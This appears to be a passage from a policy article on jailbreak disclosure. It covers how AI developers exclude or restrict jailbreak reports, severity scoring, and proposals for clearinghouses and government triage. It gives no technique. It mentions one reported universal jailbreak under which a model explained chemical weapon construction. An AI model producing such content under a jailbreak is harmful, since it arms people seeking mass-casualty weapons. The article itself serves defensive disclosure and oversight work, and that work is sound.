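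Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers that people use the reporting buttons in its products, which give researchers no way to describe a technique. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address. One researcher, Barton-Cooper, says that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

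Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than its biology programme. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though the programme doesn't pay. The two authors think outside pressure explains the difference, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the June order and left the biology one closed. That is plausible, although Anthropic may also consider biological jailbreaks too dangerous to discuss publicly.

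Under CJS, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, so a non-disclosure agreement can make a finding look less severe. Confidentiality does reduce the immediate risk, but one leak would raise the discoverability score from lowest to highest, and someone else may find the technique independently. A developer therefore shouldn't use the lower score as a reason to delay the fix.

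An AI Frontiers article proposes that developers accept jailbreak reports all year, publish their rubrics and share jailbreaks with one another. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak. They could also describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025, and the article calls on them to publish how much they use it.

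For the longer term, the article recommends an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a publication deadline. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process. Its success depends on developers choosing to take part.

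CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one and try it on other companies' models. They would then assess it on four axes: universality, depth (whether it works for a single answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task), unlocks (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the technique). Neither industry scale scores depth separately. The greater the risk, the stronger the response would be, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access.

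A government body could compare models without relying on developers' ratings of their own models, and it would have ready access to the officials who act on its findings. But the administration was a party to the June dispute, so companies might trust an independent clearinghouse more. A weakness of the clearinghouse in the AI Frontiers proposal is that developers would pay for its bounties.

Either kind of body could have run the missing test on Amazon's technique, if officials had given it more than a day.
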